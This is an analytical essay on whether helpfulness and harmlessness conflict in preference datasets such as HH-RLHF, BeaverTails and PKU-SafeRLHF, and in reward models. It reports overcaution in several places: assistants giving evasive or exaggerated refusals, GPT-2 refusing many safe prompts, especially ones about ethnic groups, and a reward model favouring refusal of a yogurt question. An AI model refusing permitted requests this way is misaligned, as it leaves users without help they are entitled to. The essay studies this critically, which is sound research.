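A toy version makes the idea concrete. Let *e*(*y*) measure how fully a reply *y* engages with the request, with refusals at the negative end. Suppose that workers in ordinary conversations always pick the more engaged reply, and that workers in red-teaming conversations always find the more engaged reply more harmful. Then the three kinds of training lead to these reward models:

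- helpfulness data only: *r* = *e*(*y*)
- harmlessness data only: *r* = −*e*(*y*)
- both: *r* = *c*(*x*) · *e*(*y*), where *c*(*x*) is +1 if the prompt *x* is ordinary and −1 if it is a red-teaming prompt

Each of the first two models gets everything wrong on the other's data, while the combined model gets everything right if it can compute *c*(*x*). This would explain why larger models were less affected by changes in the mixture, since they are better at telling a reasonable request from a harmful one. The crude model that reacted only to the word "knife" could not make this distinction reliably, and a reward model that misclassifies a prompt applies the wrong standard to it.

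The two sets of prompts are easy to tell apart. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues recorded a language model's internal activity as it processed each prompt and measured how far this activity was from what is typical for helpfulness prompts. Given one random prompt from each set, their best detector scored the red-teaming prompt as more unusual about 85% of the time. When the detector was given ten harmful examples, the figure for a large model was 94%. The network's activity therefore contains information about which set a prompt came from, but it is only a conjecture that the reward models use it.

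If the conjecture is right, below-chance accuracy can arise without any conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers could have favored replies that engaged with the request on the helpfulness prompts and disfavored them on the red-teaming prompts, even if every red-teaming prompt had a possible reply that was both the most helpful and the most harmless.

But the success of mixed training isn't evidence against value conflict either. The training data never contain a pair of replies in which one person called a reply more helpful and another called the same reply more harmful. Even if a reward model predicted every choice in the data correctly, we couldn't infer from that how often the two goals conflict.

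### Why the models learned to refuse

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) calls the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness fundamental, since a model can be harmless by refusing to help. Refusing is harmless, but a model could also give other harmless replies, and the way Anthropic collected its data made those hard to learn.

A model asked to help with a robbery could decline flatly, or it could explain what is wrong with the plan and try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues called a model that tries to dissuade the user this way a "hostage negotiator". To learn to prefer such replies, a reward model would need comparisons in which a worker picked a skilful reply over a merely safe one. The red-teaming workers instead picked the worse reply each time, and the conversation continued from there. After the first turn, the model had often already behaved badly,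 and the worker was comparing a bad reply with a slightly less bad one. The data therefore taught reward models what to avoid but had almost no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests.

The team chose this design because it wanted workers to explore the models' weaknesses fully. In early versions of the task, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply, which confused some of them and led to errors.

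The consequences appeared when the team used the reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. To score well on red-teaming prompts, the assistant only had to recognise a harmful request and say something like "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful. During training, its harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the human data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the normal range. Some assistants trained this way gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

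The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This looks like moving along a frontier between two values, because the assistant becomes more forthcoming as that share rises and more cautious as it falls. But the frontier depends on which replies the model has learned to give, and this model had not learned to reply as a hostage negotiator would.

The rating instructions mattered as well. For the later *Constitutional AI* tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer the more thoughtful reply if two replies were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness between the helpfulness-only model and the model trained on both goals came out much smaller than before. The researchers think that the new instruction lowered the scores of the evasive model and raised those of the other. They had also moved to a different company's workers, so the instruction may not explain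 the whole change. In the same tests, models trained with harmlessness judgements from an AI were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than the models trained on human judgements, and they were hardly ever evasive. (The split between prompts remained, since the AI judged harmlessness on red-teaming prompts and people judged helpfulness on ordinary ones.)

The measured loss of helpfulness from harmlessness training depended on the prompts. When workers judged only helpfulness in their own conversations, they preferred assistants trained only for helpfulness to assistants trained for both goals. But Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose high-quality example conversations and compared the assistants' replies with theirs. Workers preferred the replies of the assistant trained for both goals to the writers' replies 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpfulness-only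 assistant, which reverses the order. Bai and colleagues presume the order reversed because the writers' prompts differed from the workers' usual conversations. A five-point difference in a side experiment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with harmlessness training reducing helpfulness on some prompts and not others.

In their conclusion, Bai and colleagues attributed the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness partly to a lack of data on good responses to harmful requests. They still expected the tension to be real, with caution reducing performance somewhat at the margin. That seems a fair reading of their evidence, although the experiments support the explanation about data collection better than the claim that the two values conflict.

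### What an audit found in the data

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, went through the dataset by hand. They took a random tenth of the 42,000 replies that counted as the harmless choice and sorted them into three classes:

| Class | Share of "harmless" choices |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declines for safety reasons, or explains what is wrong and gives advice | 11.8% |
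| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question, or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: complies with the request or expresses hateful opinions, but less badly than the alternative | 43.7% |

The auditors labelled the conversations themselves, and only once each, so the exact shares could be somewhat off. Still, in nearly half of the sample, the reply was harmless because the model had failed to do anything useful. Training on such pairs gives a reward model plenty of evidence that incompetence is safe. That evidence, rather than any harm in competence itself, leads it to undervalue competent answers elsewhere.

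The prompts in the two halves also differ in ways that have little to do with values. Many helpfulness prompts are about food, history and holidays, while many harmlessness prompts involve slurs and crime. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness half. Some prompts collected for red-teaming aren't hostile, such as one in which a worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

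Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older language models that had not already had extensive safety training on the dataset. They sampled 25 responses to each XSTest prompt and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Both | 33.7% | 61.2% |
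| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Both | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Both | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The models trained on both halves learned something about which prompts are dangerous, since they refused unsafe prompts about two to three times as often as safe ones. But much of their gain in safety came with unnecessary refusals of safe prompts. The auditors suspected that the models were reacting to particular words, so they made a version of the dataset that excluded prompts mentioning any of 50 identity terms. With this version, GPT-2's refusals fell from 34% to 23% on safe prompts and from 61% to 49% on unsafe ones. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts hardly changed. In a separate test, GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans and 20% of those about older people. Some of these refusals may be failures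 to understand the prompt, which the search for "sorry" also catches, but the user gets no answer in either case.

Chehbouni and colleagues end their audit with a survey of 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues. They report that half of these papers attribute the trade-off to safety itself rather than to crude objectives or poor data. That count is a little too high, because they searched for words like "balance" and "tax", and "alignment tax" usually refers to a general loss of ability, which Bai and colleagues found only in small models. But the pattern they describe is real and continues. *Which Preferences to Train On?*, from October 2026, cites Bai and colleagues in its introduction for the claim that human values conflict.

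The auditors accept that the goals can conflict, as when someone asks for instructions on how to kill a person. But they object to papers that use such cases to excuse a model for refusing a safe question because the question mentions an ethnic group.

### Neurons that serve both goals

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the conflict inside reward models. Starting from six small language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, they trained separate reward models on the helpfulness half of the data, the harmlessness half, and both together. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models.

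Models trained on both goals were less accurate than models trained on only one. In the SmolLM2 family, the gap shrank from about 6 percentage points in the smallest model to 4 in the middle one and 1 in the largest. In the GPT-2 family, it ranged from about 3.5 to 6 points and didn't shrink steadily with model size.

The researchers also found that the combined models were right on only about 60% of the test items that at least one specialist got right. This sounds worse than it is, because when two specialists disagree about nearly every pair, one of them is right nearly every time, so the combined model would have to be almost perfect to score 100%.

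To find out which neurons mattered, Tanwar and Atanasova *ablated* the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data, meaning they set those neurons' output to zero. Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness specialists lowered harmlessness scores by an average of 12 points and slightly raised helpfulness scores. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness specialists lowered helpfulness scores by 7 points and raised harmlessness scores by about 5. The researchers concluded that these neurons promote one goal and often suppress the other.

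The detailed results allow a less dramatic explanation. These are accuracies before and after ablation on four tests where guessing gives 50%:

| Test | Harmlessness specialists | Helpfulness specialists |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 99% → 71% | 12% → 27% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 6% → 33% | 91% → 70% |
| AlpacaEval, easy | 18% → 35% | 87% → 69% |
| LLMBar, with a misleading answer to a similar instruction | 74% → 62% | 23% → 31% |

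These figures all move towards 50%, as do most of the others. Damaging a reward model that is wrong 94% of the time will improve it, because random scores would be right half the time. The ablated neurons clearly carry much of the signal that separates good replies from bad ones. But the gains on the opposite goal could come just from disrupting the specialists' systematic errors, so they don't show that the neurons suppress anything else.

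The stronger evidence for interference comes from neurons that the two specialists share. About half of the selected neurons were shared, compared with 30% in random selections that kept the same proportion of neurons in each layer. Ablating the shared neurons in a combined model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by about a point or less.

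Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the combined model, a method called *patching*. They scored a test +1 if both specialists' activity changed the result in the same direction and −1 if it changed the result in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. So the same neurons pulled the combined model in opposite directions, depending on which specialist the activity came from. On helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, too close to zero to suggest much opposition.

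This is good evidence that the two kinds of training compete for the same parts of a small network, but not that the goals conflict within any single prompt. In the toy model above, *e*(*y*) measures how fully a reply engages with the request. It counts in a reply's favour for the helpfulness specialist and against it for the harmlessness specialist. A neuron that tracked *e*(*y*) would be shared and important, and patching it from the two specialists would push the combined model in opposite directions. This would happen even if the helpfulness data were entirely about cooking, the harmlessness data were entirely about robbery, and no prompt brought the two goals into conflict.

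The trade-off shrinks as the SmolLM2 models get larger, which fits this explanation because a larger network has more room to represent the type of prompt separately from the type of reply. The GPT-2 models don't show the same trend, and six small models are too few to be conclusive. To connect interference with value conflict, researchers would need to repeat the patching on models trained on pairs that people judged for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and check whether the neurons' opposing effects are strongest on pairs where the two judgements disagree.

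## PKU-SafeRLHF: both goals judged on the same pair of responses

Researchers at Peking University have released two datasets in which people compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, which supplied the conflicting pairs that Li and colleagues counted. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor.

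### Two stages of annotation

The BeaverTails prompts are the opening questions of red-teaming conversations, many of them from Anthropic's data. Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, answered each question several times. More than 70 crowdworkers then judged the responses in two stages.

In the first stage, workers checked each response, together with its question, against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, drug abuse and privacy violations. They labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A response to a harmful question could still be safe, for instance if it steered the user away from the plan. In the second stage, workers saw one prompt with several responses and ranked them for helpfulness, then separately for harmlessness. They judged helpfulness in the narrow sense, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine counted as helpful. On harmlessness, a response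 labelled safe in the first stage always ranked above an unsafe one.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Safety labels | 333,963, on 99,734 different responses | 265,000 |
| Comparisons | 361,903 for each goal | 166,800, with separate and overall judgements |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19, with three levels of severity |
| Annotators | Over 70 crowdworkers | About 28 people, working with an AI |
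| Source of responses | Alpaca-7B | Three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |

The group separated the two judgements because workers had trouble combining them. In an experiment reported in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), workers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they had to give a single merged judgement. Some of that drop probably comes from pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer. To pick a winner, a worker has to decide how much each goal counts, and different workers will decide differently.

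Still, random choices would agree 50% of the time, so none of these figures is high. In the full BeaverTails release, agreement was 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as for Dai and colleagues' merged judgement. Workers agreed much more often (81.68%) on whether a response was safe.

### Why two responses are the minimum

The within-prompt correlation depends on how far each response's scores are from its prompt's average. With one response per prompt, that distance is always zero, so we need at least two responses to learn anything about the relation within a prompt. If two responses differ by Δ*x* in helpfulness and Δ*y* in harmlessness, their scores are Δ*x*/2 and Δ*y*/2 away from the prompt's averages, and the covariance within the prompt is Δ*x*Δ*y*/4.

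A correlation over two points is always +1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so we have to average over many prompts. The annotators also recorded only which response was better, not by how much. If we again score each ranking as +1 or −1, and the two rankings disagree in a share *c* of the pairs, the correlation is 1 − 2*c*.

A pair also can't show whether a third response would have been better, as the list of products never to mix was for the gas question. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, which makes a better response more likely to appear. But they then split each set into all possible pairs (three pairs from three responses, 15 from six), and training a model on one pair at a time doesn't show it that a third response beat both.

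### How often the two rankings conflict

Li and colleagues' figure of 53.83% for BeaverTails appears to be the only published share of conflicting pairs for either dataset. If workers had made each ranking at random, 50% of the pairs would have conflicted, and the reported share corresponds to a correlation of just −0.08. Li and colleagues nevertheless took it as a sign of the goals' "strong conflicting nature".

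For comparison, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The better summary was the longer one in 60% of pairs, which gives a correlation of −0.20 between quality and brevity. By this measure, quality conflicts with brevity more than helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness.

However, the BeaverTails figure probably understates the conflict, because ranking errors push the share of conflicting pairs towards 50%. Suppose that every pair has a correct order on each goal, and that each worker finds it with a fixed probability, making errors independently. The agreement rates in the full release then imply that workers are right about 75% of the time on helpfulness and 73% on harmlessness. At these error rates, 38% of pairs would appear to conflict if none did, and 62% if all did. A recorded share of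 53.83% would then mean that about two thirds of pairs truly conflict, which gives a correlation of −0.33. This correction is crude, since workers surely make more mistakes on close pairs, but it shows that a recorded correlation near zero is compatible with a moderate trade-off among these responses.

What a conflict means depends on whether the responses are safe in the first place:

| Safe responses in the pair | If the more helpful response is the less harmless one |
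|---|---|
| Both | The developer can pick the more helpful response and still have a safe one |
| One | The unsafe response is more helpful, so the developer must choose between the goals |
| Neither | The developer should want a different response altogether |

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives examples of the first two kinds. Newer models responded to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and reward models scored the responses. One prompt asked for a senator's home address. The response that gave an address scored 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while the refusal scored −0.46 and 15.13. Another prompt asked how to make a phishing website more convincing. Both responses refused, but the one that also offered guidance on legitimate alternatives scored 16.87 points higher for helpfulness and 6.19 points lower for harmlessness. Both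 pairs are conflicts under Li and colleagues' definition, but only the prompt about the senator requires a choice between a useful response and a safe one. The paper also reports conflicts between two bare refusals, from which a model can't learn how to be both helpful and safe.

Nobody seems to have published how the conflicts divide among the three rows of the table. Dai and colleagues charted how many of their pairs had two, one or no safe responses, but not how often the helpfulness and safety rankings disagreed in each group. Both datasets are public and include the rankings and the safety labels, so counting the conflicts in each row would take only a few lines of code.

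The overall share of unsafe labels, 55.36% in BeaverTails, puts a rough limit on the middle row. If every prompt were equally likely to get an unsafe response, and the responses were independent, 2 × 0.5536 × 0.4464 = 49% of pairs would have one safe and one unsafe response. But some prompts must draw unsafe responses much more often than others, which makes mixed pairs rarer. So in about half of the pairs or more, the two responses are either both safe or both unsafe, and a conflict between the two goals is not a choice between a safe response and an unsafe one.

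Conflicting pairs of any kind can still make training less effective. Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant to make the preferred response in each pair more likely. A conflicting pair pushes the assistant toward both responses at once. When they trained on sets of equal size with 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% conflicting pairs, average scores on both goals fell as the share rose. At 90%, one version of the method scored close to the model before this training. A developer who saw only these poor results might blame a conflict between safety and helpfulness, when the immediate cause was that the conflicting pairs contained no response that was better on both goals.

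Training on separate rankings can also raise both scores. Ji, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned three Alpaca models on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the new versions beat the originals in about 87% of comparisons on helpfulness and in 86.5% to 94% on harmlessness. The originals were weak enough to improve on both goals without coming near the point where improving one would mean worsening the other, so this result doesn't show whether the goals conflict for better models.

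### Risky prompts, weak models and disputed labels

The researchers chose the prompts for their risk, and few people who use an assistant for recipes or poems would send it anything similar, so the share of conflicts can't be applied to ordinary requests. A model with 70 billion parameters wrote 63.6% of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, taking one category of harm at a time and writing versions that ranged from minor to severe. A model without safety training wrote another 14%.

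The responses were also produced in an unusual way. For BeaverTails, the researchers sampled from Alpaca-7B at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, and some responses came out garbled. For PKU-SafeRLHF, they generated one response at the default setting and ten at a higher temperature, then kept good ones that differed from each other. This reduced garbled and unclear text by 32%. But because the researchers selected for difference, the responses in a pair probably differ more than two responses sampled in the ordinary way would, and a correlation computed from such pairs reflects that selection as well as the model.

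A safer model would produce a different mix of pairs from the same questions. On Dai and colleagues' test prompts, 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses were harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. Almost any pair from the later model would have two safe responses, so the developer would rarely have to choose between a helpful response and a safe one. *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models* (2024) reports a positive correlation between safety and helpfulness (0.579) in data that a model generated itself, because many of the responses were both safe and helpful. That correlation was measured across all the data, so it may partly reflect differences between prompts.

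The safety labels are also in dispute. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF again. It rated 82.2% of the "chosen" responses unsafe, although these were supposed to be the safer ones. A response can be unsafe and still be safer than the alternative, so the paper goes too far in calling the labels "effectively inverted". Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which made up 16.0% of the total. Only about 2% of pairs therefore had two safe responses. By this judge's standard, most pairs belong in the bottom row of the table, unless its judgments of which response was safer often differed from the annotators'.

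*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes the same dataset differently. It reports that many of the harmlessness comparisons in the pairs it used set a refusal against a clearly unsafe response (the middle row). It also reports that the responses chosen as more helpful were mostly benign. If so, conflicts where the unsafe response is more helpful should be fairly rare.

The discrepancy may come partly from different samples of the data and partly from different safety standards. *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter safety policy to PKU-SafeRLHF and examined the labels that changed. Most were borderline cases in which a response gave neutral facts that someone could use to do harm. The original annotators judged whether the response neutralised the risk in the question, while the stricter policy is based on whether the response could help someone cause harm. These disagreements are systematic,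 so collecting more labels under either standard wouldn't remove them. Anyone who publishes the missing breakdown should therefore report it under more than one definition of "safe".

Using reward models instead of people to judge responses can make the conflict look much larger. *Which Preferences to Train On?* sampled responses to BeaverTails prompts and scored them with two small reward models, one trained on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and the other on the harmlessness half. The two models ranked pairs of responses the same way only 26.1% of the time, compared with 46.17% for the human rankings. The responses came from a different model, which could explain some of the gap. But the figure was almost the same (26.0%) on HH-RLHF's own prompts, many of which are harmless, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the reward models. For example, the harmlessness model rewarded assistants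 for refusing to discuss the health benefits of yogurt.

### One response per prompt

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) collected only one response to each of its 1,250 prompts, from either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, so it cannot compare the safety and helpfulness of two responses to the same prompt. Human annotators rated the severity of harm in each prompt and response from 0 to 3, and the response's relevance from 1 to 3. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%.

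The researchers say that their data reveal a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They point to eight cases in which a model answered an already harmful prompt with something worse. All eight responses got the top score for relevance, while some of the safe responses were generic refusals with the lowest score. But the full results hardly support a trade-off:

| Severity of response | Responses | Share with top relevance score |
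|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | 1,109 | 91.1% |
| 1 | 95 | 92.6% |
| 2 | 39 | 64.1% |
| 3 | 7 | 85.7% |

Safe responses were about as relevant as mildly harmful ones and more relevant than moderately harmful ones. This is partly because of the scoring, under which a refusal could also get full marks if it included an explanation and a safe alternative.

Even a strong correlation in these data would have been ambiguous. With one response per prompt, we can't tell how much of a response's score is typical of its prompt and how much is due to chance in sampling. A highly relevant, harmful response might come from a prompt that always gets such responses, or it might have occurred by chance on a prompt that usually gets a good refusal. A second response to each prompt would have helped distinguish these cases. Hu and colleagues sent another 600 prompts to six models each, but they graded those responses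 only for severity, and comparing different models doesn't show how much one model's responses to the same prompt vary.

### Overall preference against safety

Many datasets record only which response people preferred overall. Two recent studies compared such preferences with separate measures of safety for the same pairs.

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) used ratings from clinicians who compared AI answers to medical questions without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians chose the better answer and rated both from −2 to +2 on criteria that included harmlessness and accuracy. About 5,200 comparisons had complete data. Clinicians rated the preferred answer less harmless than the rejected one in 4% of these comparisons, equally harmless in 42%, and more harmless in 54%.

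When the two answers differed in harmlessness, the clinician preferred the safer one 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, and their figures do show that a vote often carries no information about safety, but the two rarely conflicted. BeaverTails had an even split, and there are good reasons for the difference. A medical answer that recommends a dangerous dose is unhelpful as well as harmful, while instructions for making methamphetamine may do exactly what the user wants. The clinicians could also consider safety when they voted, and the person who cast each vote also gave the ratings.

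In the study, the correlation between preference and harmlessness was 0.25 among short responses and −0.14 among long ones. The correlation between preference and accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.01. The preference measure is a Bradley–Terry score, which summarises how often a model wins its comparisons, so each data point is a model rather than an answer. These correlations therefore don't establish that clinicians stop noticing danger when an answer is long. With about a dozen models, 0.25 and −0.14 are both compatible with no correlation. The models also answered different mixes of cases, and some got more of the difficult questions about medical images.

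The votes give better evidence on length. Preferred answers tended to be longer, and length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where 1 would be perfect prediction). All the features together reached only 0.731, so the predictive power of the two sets overlaps a great deal. Clear and complete answers were often also safe and accurate, and we can't tell from the votes alone which quality the clinicians were responding to.

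The other study, *Helpful or Safe?*, examined UltraFeedback, a popular dataset for training chatbots. Its original labels rate answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, but a widely used version reduces these ratings to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer per prompt. The researchers rescored 500 random pairs with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models matched the chosen/rejected labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A safety scorer trained on BeaverTails matched them only 45.2% of the time, which is below chance (*p* = 0.033).

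The researchers think this suggests that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. They may be right, but 45.2% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only −0.10, and with 500 pairs the true rate could easily be anywhere from 41% to just under 50%. UltraFeedback also consists mostly of ordinary requests, like the earlier question about cooking squash, so if the safety scorer rated longer or more detailed answers slightly lower, that would be enough to produce this result.

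## Reward-model scores and why they do not compare across prompts

The automatic scorers in the UltraFeedback study only had to rank two answers to the same prompt. Researchers often also compare reward-model scores across prompts, by plotting the scores of responses to hundreds of prompts on one chart or computing one correlation over all of them. This assumes that a score of 3 means the same thing for a question about cooking squash as for a question about robbing a bank, but the usual way of training reward models gives no reason to expect that.

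### What comparisons determine

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The training loss for a pair is the negative log of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice.

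Now add a number *c*(*x*), the prompt's *offset*, to the score of every response to *x*. Each prompt can have a different offset. The difference between two responses becomes

[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *y*₂) + *c*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)

Adding the same offset to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged, because the offset cancels when two of those responses are compared. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons identify a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help determine that shift.

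*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) gives the standard remedy for a single set of items, which is to require that their scores add up to zero. One such rule is enough for the players in a chess league, where a chain of games connects everyone. But annotators don't compare answers to different prompts, such as one about squash and one about robbery, so a reward model would need a separate rule for each prompt.

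Training an assistant with the reward model doesn't reveal the offsets either. The usual method penalises the assistant for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal result, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(*r*/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty. An offset multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every response to a prompt, and the factor cancels because the probabilities must add up to 1. A reward model whose offsets vary widely between prompts can therefore still work well for training an assistant.

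### How offsets can reverse a correlation

Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness, another scores harmlessness, and two prompts, A and B, have two responses each. On both prompts, the more helpful response scores one point higher on helpfulness and one point lower on harmlessness. The table shows how the pooled correlation changes if both models add the same offset to their scores on prompt B. Each bracket gives a response's helpfulness score, then its harmlessness score.

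| Offset on prompt B | Responses to prompt A | Responses to prompt B | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | −1 |
| 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 2), (2, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (3, 4), (4, 3) | +0.8 |

All three rows fit any set of human comparisons equally well, since they give the same 73% probability to the same choices. The within-prompt correlation is −1 in every row, but a researcher who looked only at the pooled correlation could report a perfect trade-off, no relation, or a positive relation, depending on the row. Offsets can also make a positive relation look like a trade-off. If both scores rise together within each prompt, an offset of +3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness on prompt B changes the pooled correlation from +1 to −0.8.

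Offsets change only the between-prompt part of the covariance, which the comparisons do not constrain. The within-prompt part stays the same because subtracting a prompt's average also subtracts its offset.

A real reward model computes every score with the same parameters, so its offsets will depend on something it has learned about prompts and responses, such as their topic or length, rather than vary at random. If a developer trains both reward models from the same language model, the models' offsets could well be similar, which would raise the pooled correlation.

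Many results are unaffected by these offsets. Bai and colleagues' below-chance accuracies came from ranking pairs of replies in the same conversation. The offsets also cancel in Li and colleagues' finding that average rewards rose after training, provided the same reward models scored both versions of the assistant on the same prompts. Offsets matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by accepting every response above a fixed threshold or by drawing a scatterplot.

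### A cost model with a zero point

Dai and colleagues had more than comparisons to work with, because their annotators had also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Their method, Safe RLHF, uses an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm, in which a higher score *C* means a more harmful response. For a pair in which *y*₁ is the more harmful response, the cost model's loss is

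−log *σ*(*C*(*y*₁) − *C*(*y*₂)) − log *σ*(*s*₁*C*(*y*₁)) − log *σ*(*s*₂*C*(*y*₂))

Here *σ*(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and *s* is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and always has a cost of zero. In the chess analogy, the same player now competes in every league, which puts all the leagues on one scale. Adding a constant to every cost on a prompt now changes the loss. If a harmless response has a cost of −2, its label contributes 0.13 to the loss. Adding 5 to every cost on that prompt raises the response's cost to +3 and its label's contribution to 3.05.

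The zero point is necessary because of how the method trains the assistant. Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost below zero, but this is hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost over all prompts instead. That average would mean little if every prompt had its own arbitrary offset. (It also lets very low costs on some prompts make up for harmful responses on others.)

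The labels determine which side of zero a response's cost should fall on better than they determine how far from zero it should be. If all the responses to a prompt are harmless, lowering all their costs together always reduces the loss a little further, so the loss doesn't determine how far below zero they should go. The comparison term can also work against the labels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that when two responses are both harmless, this term still pushes up the cost of the slightly less safe one, and gives examples of safe responses that the cost model classed as unsafe. Dai and colleagues' own tests suggest how common such errors are. The version of the cost model they used to compare their assistants put 85.83% of test responses on the correct side of zero and about one in seven on the wrong side.

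### Reading the scatter plots

Safe RLHF's scatter plots show reward on one axis and cost on the other. Only the cost axis has a meaningful zero, and that zero is approximate. Equal rewards on two prompts don't imply equally helpful responses.

One plot shows responses from the test set of the preference data, coloured by the annotators' safety labels. The responses form two clusters, one on each side of zero cost, which is evidence that the cost model learned to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The plot doesn't show which points belong to the same prompt, so their overall slope mixes differences within prompts with differences between prompts, including each prompt's offset in the reward.

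Four more plots show how Alpaca-7B and the models from three successive rounds of training responded to the same evaluation prompts. Alpaca's responses split almost evenly around zero cost. After the first round of training, the points shift towards lower cost. After the second, fewer have a cost above zero, and after the third, they move towards higher reward while most stay harmless. These shifts are evidence of improvement because all four plots use the same prompts and the same two scoring models, so the offsets cancel.

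The cloud of points in any one of the four plots can't show a within-prompt relation, because each model gave a single response per prompt, always choosing the most probable next word. Hu and colleagues' data can't show one either. Joining each prompt's points across the plots would be more informative, since it would show whether the prompts where cost fell most were also the ones that lost reward.

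In a figure in *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues report that the helpfulness reward is "not significantly correlated" with the safety label, whereas the cost distributions for safe and unsafe responses are clearly distinct. But they compare rewards across all prompts, and the offsets between prompts add variation unrelated to safety, so a moderate relation within prompts could be hard to see. Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models were still in use in 2026, when Chen and colleagues scored their assistants with them, reversing the sign of the cost so that higher means more harmless. Comparing training methods this way is sound as long as the test prompts are the same.

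### How much of the variance lies between prompts

The Bradley–Terry argument shows only that offsets could be large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variance in reward models' scores lies between prompts, and compared it with the share for human helpfulness ratings.

They estimated this share with an *intraclass correlation*, which corrects for chance. If each prompt has only two responses and their scores are unrelated, half of the raw variance will still lie between the prompts' averages, because an average of two scores is noisy. The intraclass correlation removes this part, so the estimate is about zero, and sometimes slightly negative, when knowing the prompt does not help predict a response's score.

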